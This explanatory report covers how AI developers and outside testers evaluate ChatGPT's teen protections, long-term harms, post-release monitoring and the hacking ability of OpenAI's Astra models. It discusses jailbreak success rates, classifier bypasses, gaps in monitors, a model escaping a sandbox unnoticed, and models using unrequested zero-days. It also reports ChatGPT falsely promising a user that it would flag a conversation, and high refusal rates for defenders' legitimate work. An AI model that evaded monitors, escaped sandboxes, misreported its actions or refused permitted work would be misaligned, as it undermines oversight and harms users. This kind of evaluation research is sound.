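| ChatGPT's reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
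| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Asked at least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

The overall share of replies with any resource barely changed, but individual topics shifted much more. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of replies to the depression prompts before the launch and in 3% afterwards. The rate fell from 64% to 32% for psychosis and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. The loss of questions also matters in a crisis, because a clinician would ask whether the teenager was safe or had taken anything.

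ChatGPT handled much of the rest well. It refused all sexual and romantic roleplay that testers asked for outright, and clinicians judged many of its crisis replies sound. In one conversation, it refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum calorie number or help her hide an eating disorder from her mother.

OpenAI's own tests would probably not have revealed the drop in referrals. The August update of GPT-5.6 did slightly better than its predecessor on the self-harm prompts for users under 18, but a reply that is kind and permitted may well pass that test without giving a hotline number. The update scored lower on self-harm with simulated users, which is more consistent with the institute's results.

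OpenAI changed ChatGPT's underlying model in the same month as it launched the teen features, so either could have caused the differences the institute found. These include the missing hotline numbers, which matter to a teenager in a crisis whatever the cause. The institute acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of the two changes, and that it did not calculate how often its raters agreed with one another.

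The parental alerts did worse. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent's account received an alert. The institute's weeks of ordinary testing produced only four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. The two after the launch arrived within an hour.

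According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than the three hours OpenAI specified, so the delay doesn't explain every missing alert. OpenAI added the waiting period to its help pages only after seeing the institute's draft, so a parent who set up alerts in August had no way to know that they didn't work immediately.

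The institute's claim about age detection is weaker because its test lasted only seven days, and OpenAI says its system can take up to two weeks. The testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, wrote about middle school and said they were 13, but ChatGPT never switched them to the teen version. A longer test would show whether the system is slow or doesn't work at all.

OpenAI also says that, in its larger-scale data, ChatGPT showed hotline resources to users under 18 more often during this period. This and the institute's result could both be true if, for example, more teenagers raised the subject or ChatGPT showed hotlines more often in conversations that did not call for one. In the institute's tests, it gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one. No one can weigh OpenAI's data against the institute's unless OpenAI publishes rates for comparable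 conversations.

In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media lists what a parent would expect from the announcement: alerts when a child is in trouble, a chatbot that doesn't imitate a friend, and help with learning instead of finished homework. Torney says the new version behaves much like the old one in all these respects. With Study mode off, ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments that testers asked for help with, though it usually suggested Study mode first.

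Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, told Fried that the launch looked like a marketing announcement without the engineering to back it up. That amounts to accusing OpenAI of rushing, but nobody has published how long it tested the features. The alerts and age detection are part of the product, not the model, so even a thorough test of the model would have missed their faults. This is an example of Rauh and colleagues' context gap.

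The institute's results also repeat a pattern from the year before. Common Sense Media (2025), working with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. All four had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but they often failed to recognise other mental-health conditions. Developers may improve first on the problems they already measure.

### Harms that take months

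Simulated users have no real relationships, so they can't show whether a chatbot makes people dependent or isolated. To measure that, researchers have to follow real people and compare them with others who used a different chatbot or none. If 1.0% of people who used an old model for three months came to depend on it in a harmful way, and a new model raised this to 1.2%, the increase would be two million people among a billion users. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 43,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, and no outside tester could arrange that before a launch.

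In a smaller trial published in March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. The trial lasted four weeks, longer than METR's evaluation of GPT-5. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more and to socialise less.

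However, the researchers did not assign people to different amounts of use, and every group used a chatbot. People who were already lonely may simply have talked to ChatGPT more. OpenAI also surveyed more than 4,000 of its users, but a survey has the same difficulty separating cause from effect.

OpenAI's safety researchers took from this work the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions. According to the *Times* investigation, which the MIT Media Lab has reposted, some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed, and the idea lapsed until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. Their criticism of the evidence was fair, but OpenAI did not need proof of causation to try a reminder that takes little effort to add and could hardly do much damage. The feature still seems limited. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, break reminders appeared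 only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in single chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who spread almost 400 prompts over several chats in three hours never saw one.

Evidence on learning is stronger. In a field experiment published in 2025, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey and gave some of them access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than pupils without one, but 17% worse in a later exam where they couldn't use it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed this harm. The researchers assigned classes at random, so the chatbot very likely caused the drop. The lessons took only a few sessions, so a developer could run a similar trial in weeks.

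We know much less about skills that people lose or never acquire over years of work. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, suspect that people are most at risk while still learning a skill, as children and new professionals are, but they present this as an untested hypothesis. They also argue that developers design tests around a typical adult, partly because their red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals. A manipulative message that a security researcher recognises at once may look like ordinary conversation to a child.

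Williams and Scurrell go further and say that static tests before release can't detect dependence or loss of skill even in principle. They are right about fixed sets of prompts, but the Turkish experiment shows that a developer could detect harms of this kind before a launch by other means.

The dispute over cause is hardest to settle for individual deaths. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With a billion users, that would be about 1.5 million people a week. Some of them will die by suicide whatever the chatbot writes, so a death after long conversations with ChatGPT doesn't prove that ChatGPT contributed. Among so many people, a small increase in risk could also cause many deaths without standing out in any statistic.

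Researchers would find it harder still to measure harm to people who never use the chatbot. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. A trial of ChatGPT's users would not have included his mother. Williams and Scurrell give other examples, such as elderly patients whose insurer allegedly used predictive software to refuse them care. A developer can't test for every such use, but it can include other people's interests in the rules it gives its graders.

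### Monitoring after release

Developers reply that they can find many of these harms only by watching how people use a model after its release. This is largely true for slow and rare effects. A company with a billion users could detect the difference between 1.0% and 1.2% in the example above if it followed people for months and measured how they were doing.

OpenAI monitors conversations mostly for a different purpose, to find dangerous ones. When its systems detect someone who plans to hurt other people, OpenAI sends the conversation to a small team of reviewers who can ban the account. ChatGPT itself recommends a hotline or professional help to suicidal users. OpenAI told Axios in September 2025 that, for privacy reasons, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* announced another option, which covers only adults who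 sign up. They can name a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *Times* investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. As a result, OpenAI did not see how many disturbing conversations users were having, and executives learned about some of them from users' emails. Monitoring, like testing before release, mainly detects the problems people have decided to look for.

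The Brooks case suggests that OpenAI could have looked earlier. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the full record of Brooks's conversations, which runs to more than a million words. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The technology to recognise the pattern therefore existed, although this doesn't show whether OpenAI ran those tools on the conversations at the time. When Brooks finally asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it said it would pass the conversation on to OpenAI for review, but it had no ability to do so.

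Automated detection also creates work for people. The summary of the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. A more sensitive classifier would make this worse unless OpenAI hired more reviewers. If people had 500 million conversations a day and the classifier flagged one in 100,000, reviewers would get 5,000 cases a day. At ten minutes each, those cases would take more than 800 hours to read, which is a full day's work for over 100 people.

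OpenAI has improved some of its methods. By its own measure, the short summaries that supply ChatGPT's "safety context" improved safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they contain some errors.

How quickly a company fixes a harm depends on how visible the harm is. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering update within three days because users posted examples widely. It did not release a version of GPT-5 that handled delusions and emotional reliance much better until October 2025, about seven months after the first emails reached its executives. A person who grows dependent on a chatbot may look like a satisfied customer in the company's data because they have longer, more frequent sessions.

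A developer's monitoring also doesn't cover everyone who uses its model. Many people encounter a model through another company's product, where the developer may see little of what happens, and anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's knowledge. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations using AI, and 9% of the small firms, monitored their systems for accuracy, drift and misuse.

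## How is hacking ability tested before release?

Testers usually measure a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off, to learn what it could do for someone who got past its refusals and classifiers. They test those protections separately. The ability tests range from written questions, which take a model seconds, to attacks on simulated company networks, which take hours.

### Questions and puzzles

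The simplest test is a set of multiple-choice questions, scored by the share the model answers correctly. For example, the model might have to pick which of four short programs has a security flaw. A good score shows that the model knows the subject, but that isn't enough to break into a computer. OpenAI's tests of Astra's hacking ability don't include multiple-choice questions, although the company still uses them in biology.

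In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model gets a small program or website with a deliberate weakness and must break in and retrieve a hidden string. A pass shows that the model can attack a small target built to be vulnerable, but a real target may have no weakness that can be exploited.

Models have improved quickly at these puzzles. In December 2024 the US government's AI testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved 45% of 40 public puzzles in a pre-release test. Particle News reported that scores on OpenAI's internal set rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired that set because models scored too high for it to measure further improvement.

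### Finding flaws in real software

A harder test, SEC-bench Pro, uses software that people run. It contains 183 confirmed flaws in the JavaScript engines of two web browsers, which run the code in web pages. The model has to find a flaw and produce an input that triggers it. Scoring is difficult because the model may crash the program through a different fault. OpenAI found that the public grader could not identify the cause of a crash accurately enough, which limited how high scores could go, so it added a second AI agent to check the cause.

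The FrontierCyber test from Irregular, the security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, sets 226 goals on current software and hardware. Irregular does not plant flaws or know in advance how to reach the goals. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, says that Astra reached 86 of the goals and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 34. Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, and neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but its predictions seem imperfect because both models did better on Hard than on Medium.

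A pass on FrontierCyber is strong evidence of hacking ability, because the model has done something to a real product that the product's makers tried to prevent. Several of Astra's successes used zero-days, flaws the makers did not know about. A pass still may not be a complete attack. In one browser challenge, Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains damage, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw. Failures are harder to interpret. Nobody knows how many of the 226 goals are achievable, so a score of 38% may be closer to the maximum than it looks.

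### Turning a known flaw into an attack

When a software maker publishes a fix, it reveals that a flaw existed. Anyone who can turn that information into a working exploit can attack people who have not yet installed the fix. Some tests measure only this skill by giving the model a description of the flaw.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. A program checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to gaining full control of the process. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if it gains full control in any one. Allowing repeated attempts suits a test of danger, since attackers can also try again, but it raises scores a good deal. A model that succeeds in 40% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

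Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that Astra's knowledge of old flaws inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then got in through a different one it knew from training.

OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, according to *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*, a blog post by the company noze. The drop from 100% probably overstates the effect of memory, because OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full control, whereas the original test also gives marks for partial progress. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the new test without being asked to.

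ExploitGym, the set of 869 flaws described earlier, is stricter because it gives no credit for partial progress. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score as 42.4%. A pass on either test doesn't show whether the model could have found the flaw without help or reached a victim's machine.

### Attacks on whole networks

A cyber range is a closed copy of a computer network on which testers can practise and measure attacks. The model starts with little or no access and must carry out many steps in sequence, recovering when one fails. Testers score it by how many steps it completes or by whether it reaches the final goal.

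UK AISI's range called The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. A later news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, says a newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for both the earlier checkpoint and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to compare models reliably, because two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint's three successes in ten attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, are more informative because no model had completed that range before.

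UK AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with stronger security controls. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by UK AISI's cyber team, reports that specialists reviewed the network's security design and that nobody planted a way in. The range therefore tests whether a model can find a way in that the network's builders did not intend.

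GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below 78% would solve all 12 less than 5% of the time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

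Thesis9 also lists reasons for caution. The safeguards were off, a set-up error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The lack of defenders may matter most. In Irregular's tests of short, well-defined tasks, Astra improved on network attacks and exploits but hardly at all on evasion, the skill of avoiding detection:

| Test | What counts as success | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
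|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Working out how a program functions without its source code, in at least one of four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Breaking software like that which OpenAI uses inside its own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Reaching a set goal on real software or hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Completing a long attack with several stages | 27% | 59% |
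| Atomic Challenges, network attack | Completing one well-defined task | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges, exploits | Completing one well-defined task | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges, evasion | Completing one well-defined task | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy | Taking over a simulated company network | None | 11 of 11 |

The National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously and told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Those organisations might have wanted the results sooner, as UK AISI published them on 1 December 2026, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's launch and nearly three months after GPT-6 Astra's.

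### How much a model helps a person

In all of these tests the model works alone, but many attackers would work with it. Researchers can measure how much the model helps people by running an uplift trial. They randomly divide volunteers into a group that may use the model and a group that has only ordinary tools such as a search engine, give both groups the same hacking tasks, and compare how many people succeed or how long they take.

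Comparing how beginners perform with and without a model is the most direct way to learn whether it makes them a threat, but it is slow. If 20% of people could finish a task without the model and 40% with it, researchers would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have to recruit and supervise those people, then repeat the trial for each model worth testing. The result also depends on who takes part, since a model that helps students may not help professionals much.

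The Astra card reports no uplift trial for hacking. OpenAI considers whether Astra reduces the skill, time and money an attacker needs, but its published hacking results come from the model working alone. These tests probably miss some danger. A skilled hacker could steer the model away from dead ends and towards promising parts of a program, and together they might complete attacks that the model couldn't complete alone.

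### High and Critical

According to Particle News's summary of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with High hacking ability could produce working zero-day exploits or help with stealthy intrusions into companies.

The upper level, Critical, has two conditions, and a model needs to meet only one of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the wording:

- **Exploits:** it is able to "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" without a person's help. It must manage this in "many hardened real-world critical systems", where hardened means well protected.
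- **Whole attacks:** it is able to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general aim.

Both conditions concern what the model can do without a skilled person guiding it, which helps explain why OpenAI relied on tests where the model works alone. Words such as "many" and "hardened" in the conditions leave room for judgement. OpenAI sets an indicative score for each main biology test, but its account of Astra's hacking tests gives no score at which a model becomes Critical.

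### How Astra came to be rated Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber risk in February 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol was still at that level in the summer. On 7 August, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the coming Astra model was Critical. The immediate measures included isolated test environments and a halt to work on Astra that did not meet the new controls (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

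OpenAI needed 25 more days to settle the question. It used the automated tests described above, but the tests by its own experts most closely match the wording of the threshold. The experts gave Astra the source code of widely used, hardened software, including a browser and the core of an operating system, and asked it to find unknown flaws and break in. Astra had web access, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts were allowed to check its results and stop it for safety, but not to give it ideas.

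Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours and the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the product people use, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Without this check, OpenAI would have counted an attack on a less protected browser as a success against the official release.

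On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model. The evidence does not quite meet the threshold as worded, which requires many systems, because it covers only the browser and the operating system. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Either OpenAI and Irregular meant different things by "hardened", or Astra did better with the time and helpers that OpenAI gave it. Because the evidence was strong but incomplete, the higher rating was the safer choice, as it required stronger protections.

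The card's chapter on hacking ability includes results from only one outside organisation, Irregular. UK AISI also tested Astra before release, but the card reports that work as a test of behaviour.

### The rating of GPT-6.2

OpenAI had less to establish when it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, because the previous Astra was already at the top level, Critical. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks and rated both Critical. In its GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI separates the hacking tests that informed this rating from those it includes for information.

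The smaller model's rating is the more significant change. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol High in late September. Eight weeks later GPT-6.2 Sol was rated Critical, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as a model for everyday work. Abilities that justified weeks of special precautions in August were available in a cheaper product by November.

The framework has no level above Critical, so the rating can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly or far more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra. Both models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, so that test can't show the difference either.

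### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic released a single model under two names on 9 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is for general use and has strict safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser ones and is for organisations that Anthropic approves.

Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so Anthropic and outside testers can measure the hacking ability of both with one set of tests, but they have to test each product's safeguards separately. For example, UK AISI found that Mythos 5.2 sometimes escaped from a simulated sandbox unnoticed, but it tested a version with the safeguards off. The finding therefore shows what the shared model can do, not what a Fable user could achieve. Testing Fable's classifiers would likewise reveal little about the safety of Mythos, which depends more on how carefully Anthropic chooses customers and on the model's own refusals.

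OpenAI similarly offers different levels of access to Astra. Most people get it with full safeguards, while approved security teams can apply for a less restricted version called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also makes special models for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) covers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a successor that the company trained to find and confirm flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets. A model with different training needs separate capability tests, because Astra's scores may not apply to it.

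Nobody can yet compare the two companies' newest models on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) has results only for OpenAI models, though the institute expects to test models from other developers.

### Testing refusals

In a safeguard test, the testers assume that the model can do harm and try to find out how hard it is to make it do so.

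OpenAI first tests the model without its classifiers, using a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that request forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The set was bound to be hard for Sol, because other AI models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier OpenAI models. Astra might also have learned to recognise a certain style of attack, so OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used in Astra's training.

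A refusal rate of 91.5% overstates a model's safety, because attackers don't stop after one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore runs a second test in which an attacker model holds a conversation with the tested model, adapts to each refusal and tries again. The tested model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

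### Testing classifiers

The released version of Astra has further protection. A fast classifier picks out conversations about hacking or biology, and a slower AI model then checks them and blocks dangerous answers. For riskier uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity and pauses an answer that looks likely to become harmful.

OpenAI tests this two-stage system on difficult examples that experts have checked, including real borderline conversations. If the first stage misses a dangerous conversation, the slower model in the second stage never sees it. If each stage caught 95% of the dangerous cases it saw, the system would catch about 90% overall. OpenAI found that the slower model performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5. The published gains in protection since then seem to come more from the main model's refusals than from the slower model.

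Testers also have to measure false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations about security comes from an attacker, and a classifier catches 99% of attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. In a million conversations, it would catch 99 attackers and flag 9,999 innocent people.

Refusals are a practical problem for defenders, who often need to do what attackers do. Axios reports that many of them have met high refusal rates across frontier models. According to OpenAI, when asked to build an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with the safeguards on standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks like those companies commission on their own systems, the rates were 7.4% and 76.9%. GPT-6.2's safeguards may be even tighter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that they could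 constrain some research into flaws.

These figures come from straightforward requests, so they don't show how the safeguards would hold up against someone who disguises what they want.

### Red teaming and the time to a bypass

Red teams look for such disguises. They are most interested in universal jailbreaks, which work for many forbidden requests without changes, because an attacker who finds one can use it throughout an attack or share it with others.

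OpenAI first retried old jailbreaks and systematic variations on them, and none produced a working exploit on ExploitBench. Only an automated search for new methods found jailbreaks that worked. Some jailbreaks disguise a request in a way that confuses the model so much that its help is useless, so the four outside red-teaming organisations counted a jailbreak only if the model could still hack well. They found none that qualified.

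How reassuring that is depends on how long the testers looked, and OpenAI's account gives no figure. The hours of skilled effort needed to break a safeguard are probably the best available measure of its strength, since every safeguard may fail eventually. By the rule of three, if testers work for 300 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the rate at which such testers find one could still be as high as one per 100 hours.

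An earlier Anthropic experiment shows why the number matters. In 2024 the company offered rewards to people who could get past prototype classifiers designed to block content about chemical and biological weapons. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic opened a revised version to the public in February 2025, and one person found a universal jailbreak within a week, after participants had spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total. The two versions differed, but the results are compatible, because 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak can't rule out a rate of one per 1,000 hours.

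However many hours testers spend, they can't try methods that nobody has thought of yet. A short testing period is especially limiting because testers need time to learn how a new set of safeguards responds. OpenAI eased this problem by telling its outside teams which layer had blocked each attempt, information that ordinary attackers don't get.

### Why OpenAI can release a Critical model

A Critical rating describes what a model can do without safeguards. OpenAI bases its release decision on the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and its framework allows release if they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". For Astra, OpenAI considered the risk both from people misusing the model and from the model itself attacking something without permission.

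The main argument for release is that defenders need these models to find and fix flaws before attackers do. Restricting access works against that aim in the short term. When Astra came out, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted this would prevent some legitimate defensive work.

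The argument against this kind of release is that it depends entirely on safeguards that OpenAI expects to be imperfect. The company thinks any model of this type probably has some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. It also recognises that a patient attacker could split a job into harmless-looking steps and spread them over several accounts.

The monitoring for unauthorised actions by the model also has gaps. It runs alongside the model's work, so the model may do damage before the monitor stops it. OpenAI does not use the monitor in one of its interfaces for software developers, and in another the monitor can send alerts about some requests but can't automatically stop the work. Anyone who stole the model's files could run it without OpenAI's monitoring, so OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them.

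The evidence for the model's ability is also stronger than the evidence for its safeguards. One working attack on a real browser proves that Astra can build one, but even a hundred failed jailbreaks don't rule out one that would work. OpenAI released the model to the public two days after announcing its Critical rating. Most of the safeguard testing came before the announcement, but outsiders had almost no time to examine the case for release beforehand.

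## Where do the hacking tests fall short?

A hacking test can rank models only while some of them still fail it. Several tests stopped being useful for this within months, and harder replacements are expensive to build and run. In 2026, some tests also led to break-ins at real companies.

### Tests that every model passes

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." David Slater, co-founder of the AI red-teaming firm Armadin, says his company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests useless. Slater has a product to promote, but other testers' results also suggest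 that these benchmarks are saturated.

The table compares earlier and later results on four tests. The result for The Last Ones, a simulated network, comes from UK AISI, and the earlier ExploitBench score comes from eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The testers may not have used the same settings.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
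| OpenAI's internal puzzles | 27% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 76% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025) |
| Irregular's hard tasks | Near zero | About 60% by March 2026 |
| The Last Ones | No model finished it before April 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts (newer Claude Mythos Preview checkpoint) |
| ExploitBench | 78.0% (Claude Mythos 5) | 100% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

If every model scores 95% on a test, the test can't be used to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Suppose 95 of a test's 100 tasks are fairly easy and the other five contain mistakes that make them impossible. A model that can barely manage the easy tasks scores 95%, and so does a model that could break into a bank's network. If the developer has promised extra safeguards above some level of ability between the two, the score doesn't show whether a model needs them. Even on a 100-task test without mistakes, small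 differences near the top don't help much, because two equally good models could easily score 93% and 97% by chance.

Easy tests are useful while models still fail them. If a model can't solve simple puzzles, its developer can reasonably argue that it couldn't attack a company on its own. Once the model solves them, the developer loses that argument but still has no proof that the model is dangerous. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber risk. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold but applied the safeguards anyway.

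High scores can also come from training models on the benchmark. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that companies may be doing this if everyone scores 95%. Cisco built an internal test because it had no better way to measure its new security models.

Similar scores on one test can hide a large difference in a related skill. On CyberGym, which tests how well models detect flaws, the Chinese developer Z.ai reported 84.5% for its GLM-5.3 model, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on ExploitBench, where the model has to turn a flaw into an attack, GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

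The highest possible score on a test may also be well below 100%. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts 898 tasks in ExploitGym, slightly more than the later Astra card does. For 198 of those tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before July 2026, and some of the 198 may be impossible. If they all are, the highest possible score is 78%, and a model that scores 75% has almost reached it.

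### What a harder test costs

Testers can make a hacking test harder by using unpublished flaws, which models can't have learned about in training. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark this way. To do it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy the flaws on the exploit market. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 20 flaws, the number in OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench, would cost $1 million to $2 million.

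The flaws would also lose their value as test material. A responsible tester would want to report each one to the software's maker, and after the maker publishes a fix, later models may learn about the flaw in training. If the tester keeps the flaw secret to preserve the test, the software's users remain exposed.

Cheaper methods have drawbacks. Tests built on recent public flaws, like OpenAI's newer ExploitBench, work only until developers train newer models. Failures on Irregular's FrontierCyber are hard to interpret because some of its goals may be impossible. One frontier AI company told Canal that its model could use the open internet as an "exploit finder", which would save money but give a model under test access to other people's systems.

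Computing costs are lower at present, though they grow quickly. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a long attempt costs about $10 on average, with a maximum below $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost about $4,800, a small fraction of the price of one unpublished flaw. But testers have to pay this again for each model or checkpoint, and harder tasks need longer attempts.

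Long attempts also take up scarce testing time. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A tester with three days of access could fit in only two of the longest runs, one after another.

### Scores rise with the budget

A model may fail a task only because the tester stopped it too early. Testers usually limit how many tokens, or word fragments, a model can read and write in each attempt. With more tokens, the model can explore further and recover from mistakes.

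UK AISI and Irregular tested how this limit affected models released up to November 2025. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, and both used tools that helped the models keep track of a long history. They found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when given more than 10 million tokens, within the 50 million limit.

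In UK AISI's tests, the success rate rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds:

25 points / 4.6 ≈ 5.4 points

If a developer had set its threshold at 20%, the model would appear well below it on the smaller test but would cross it on the larger one. If the same pattern continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens per attempt to reach 50%. Running the 96-task suite described above would then cost about $62,000 if costs rose in proportion.

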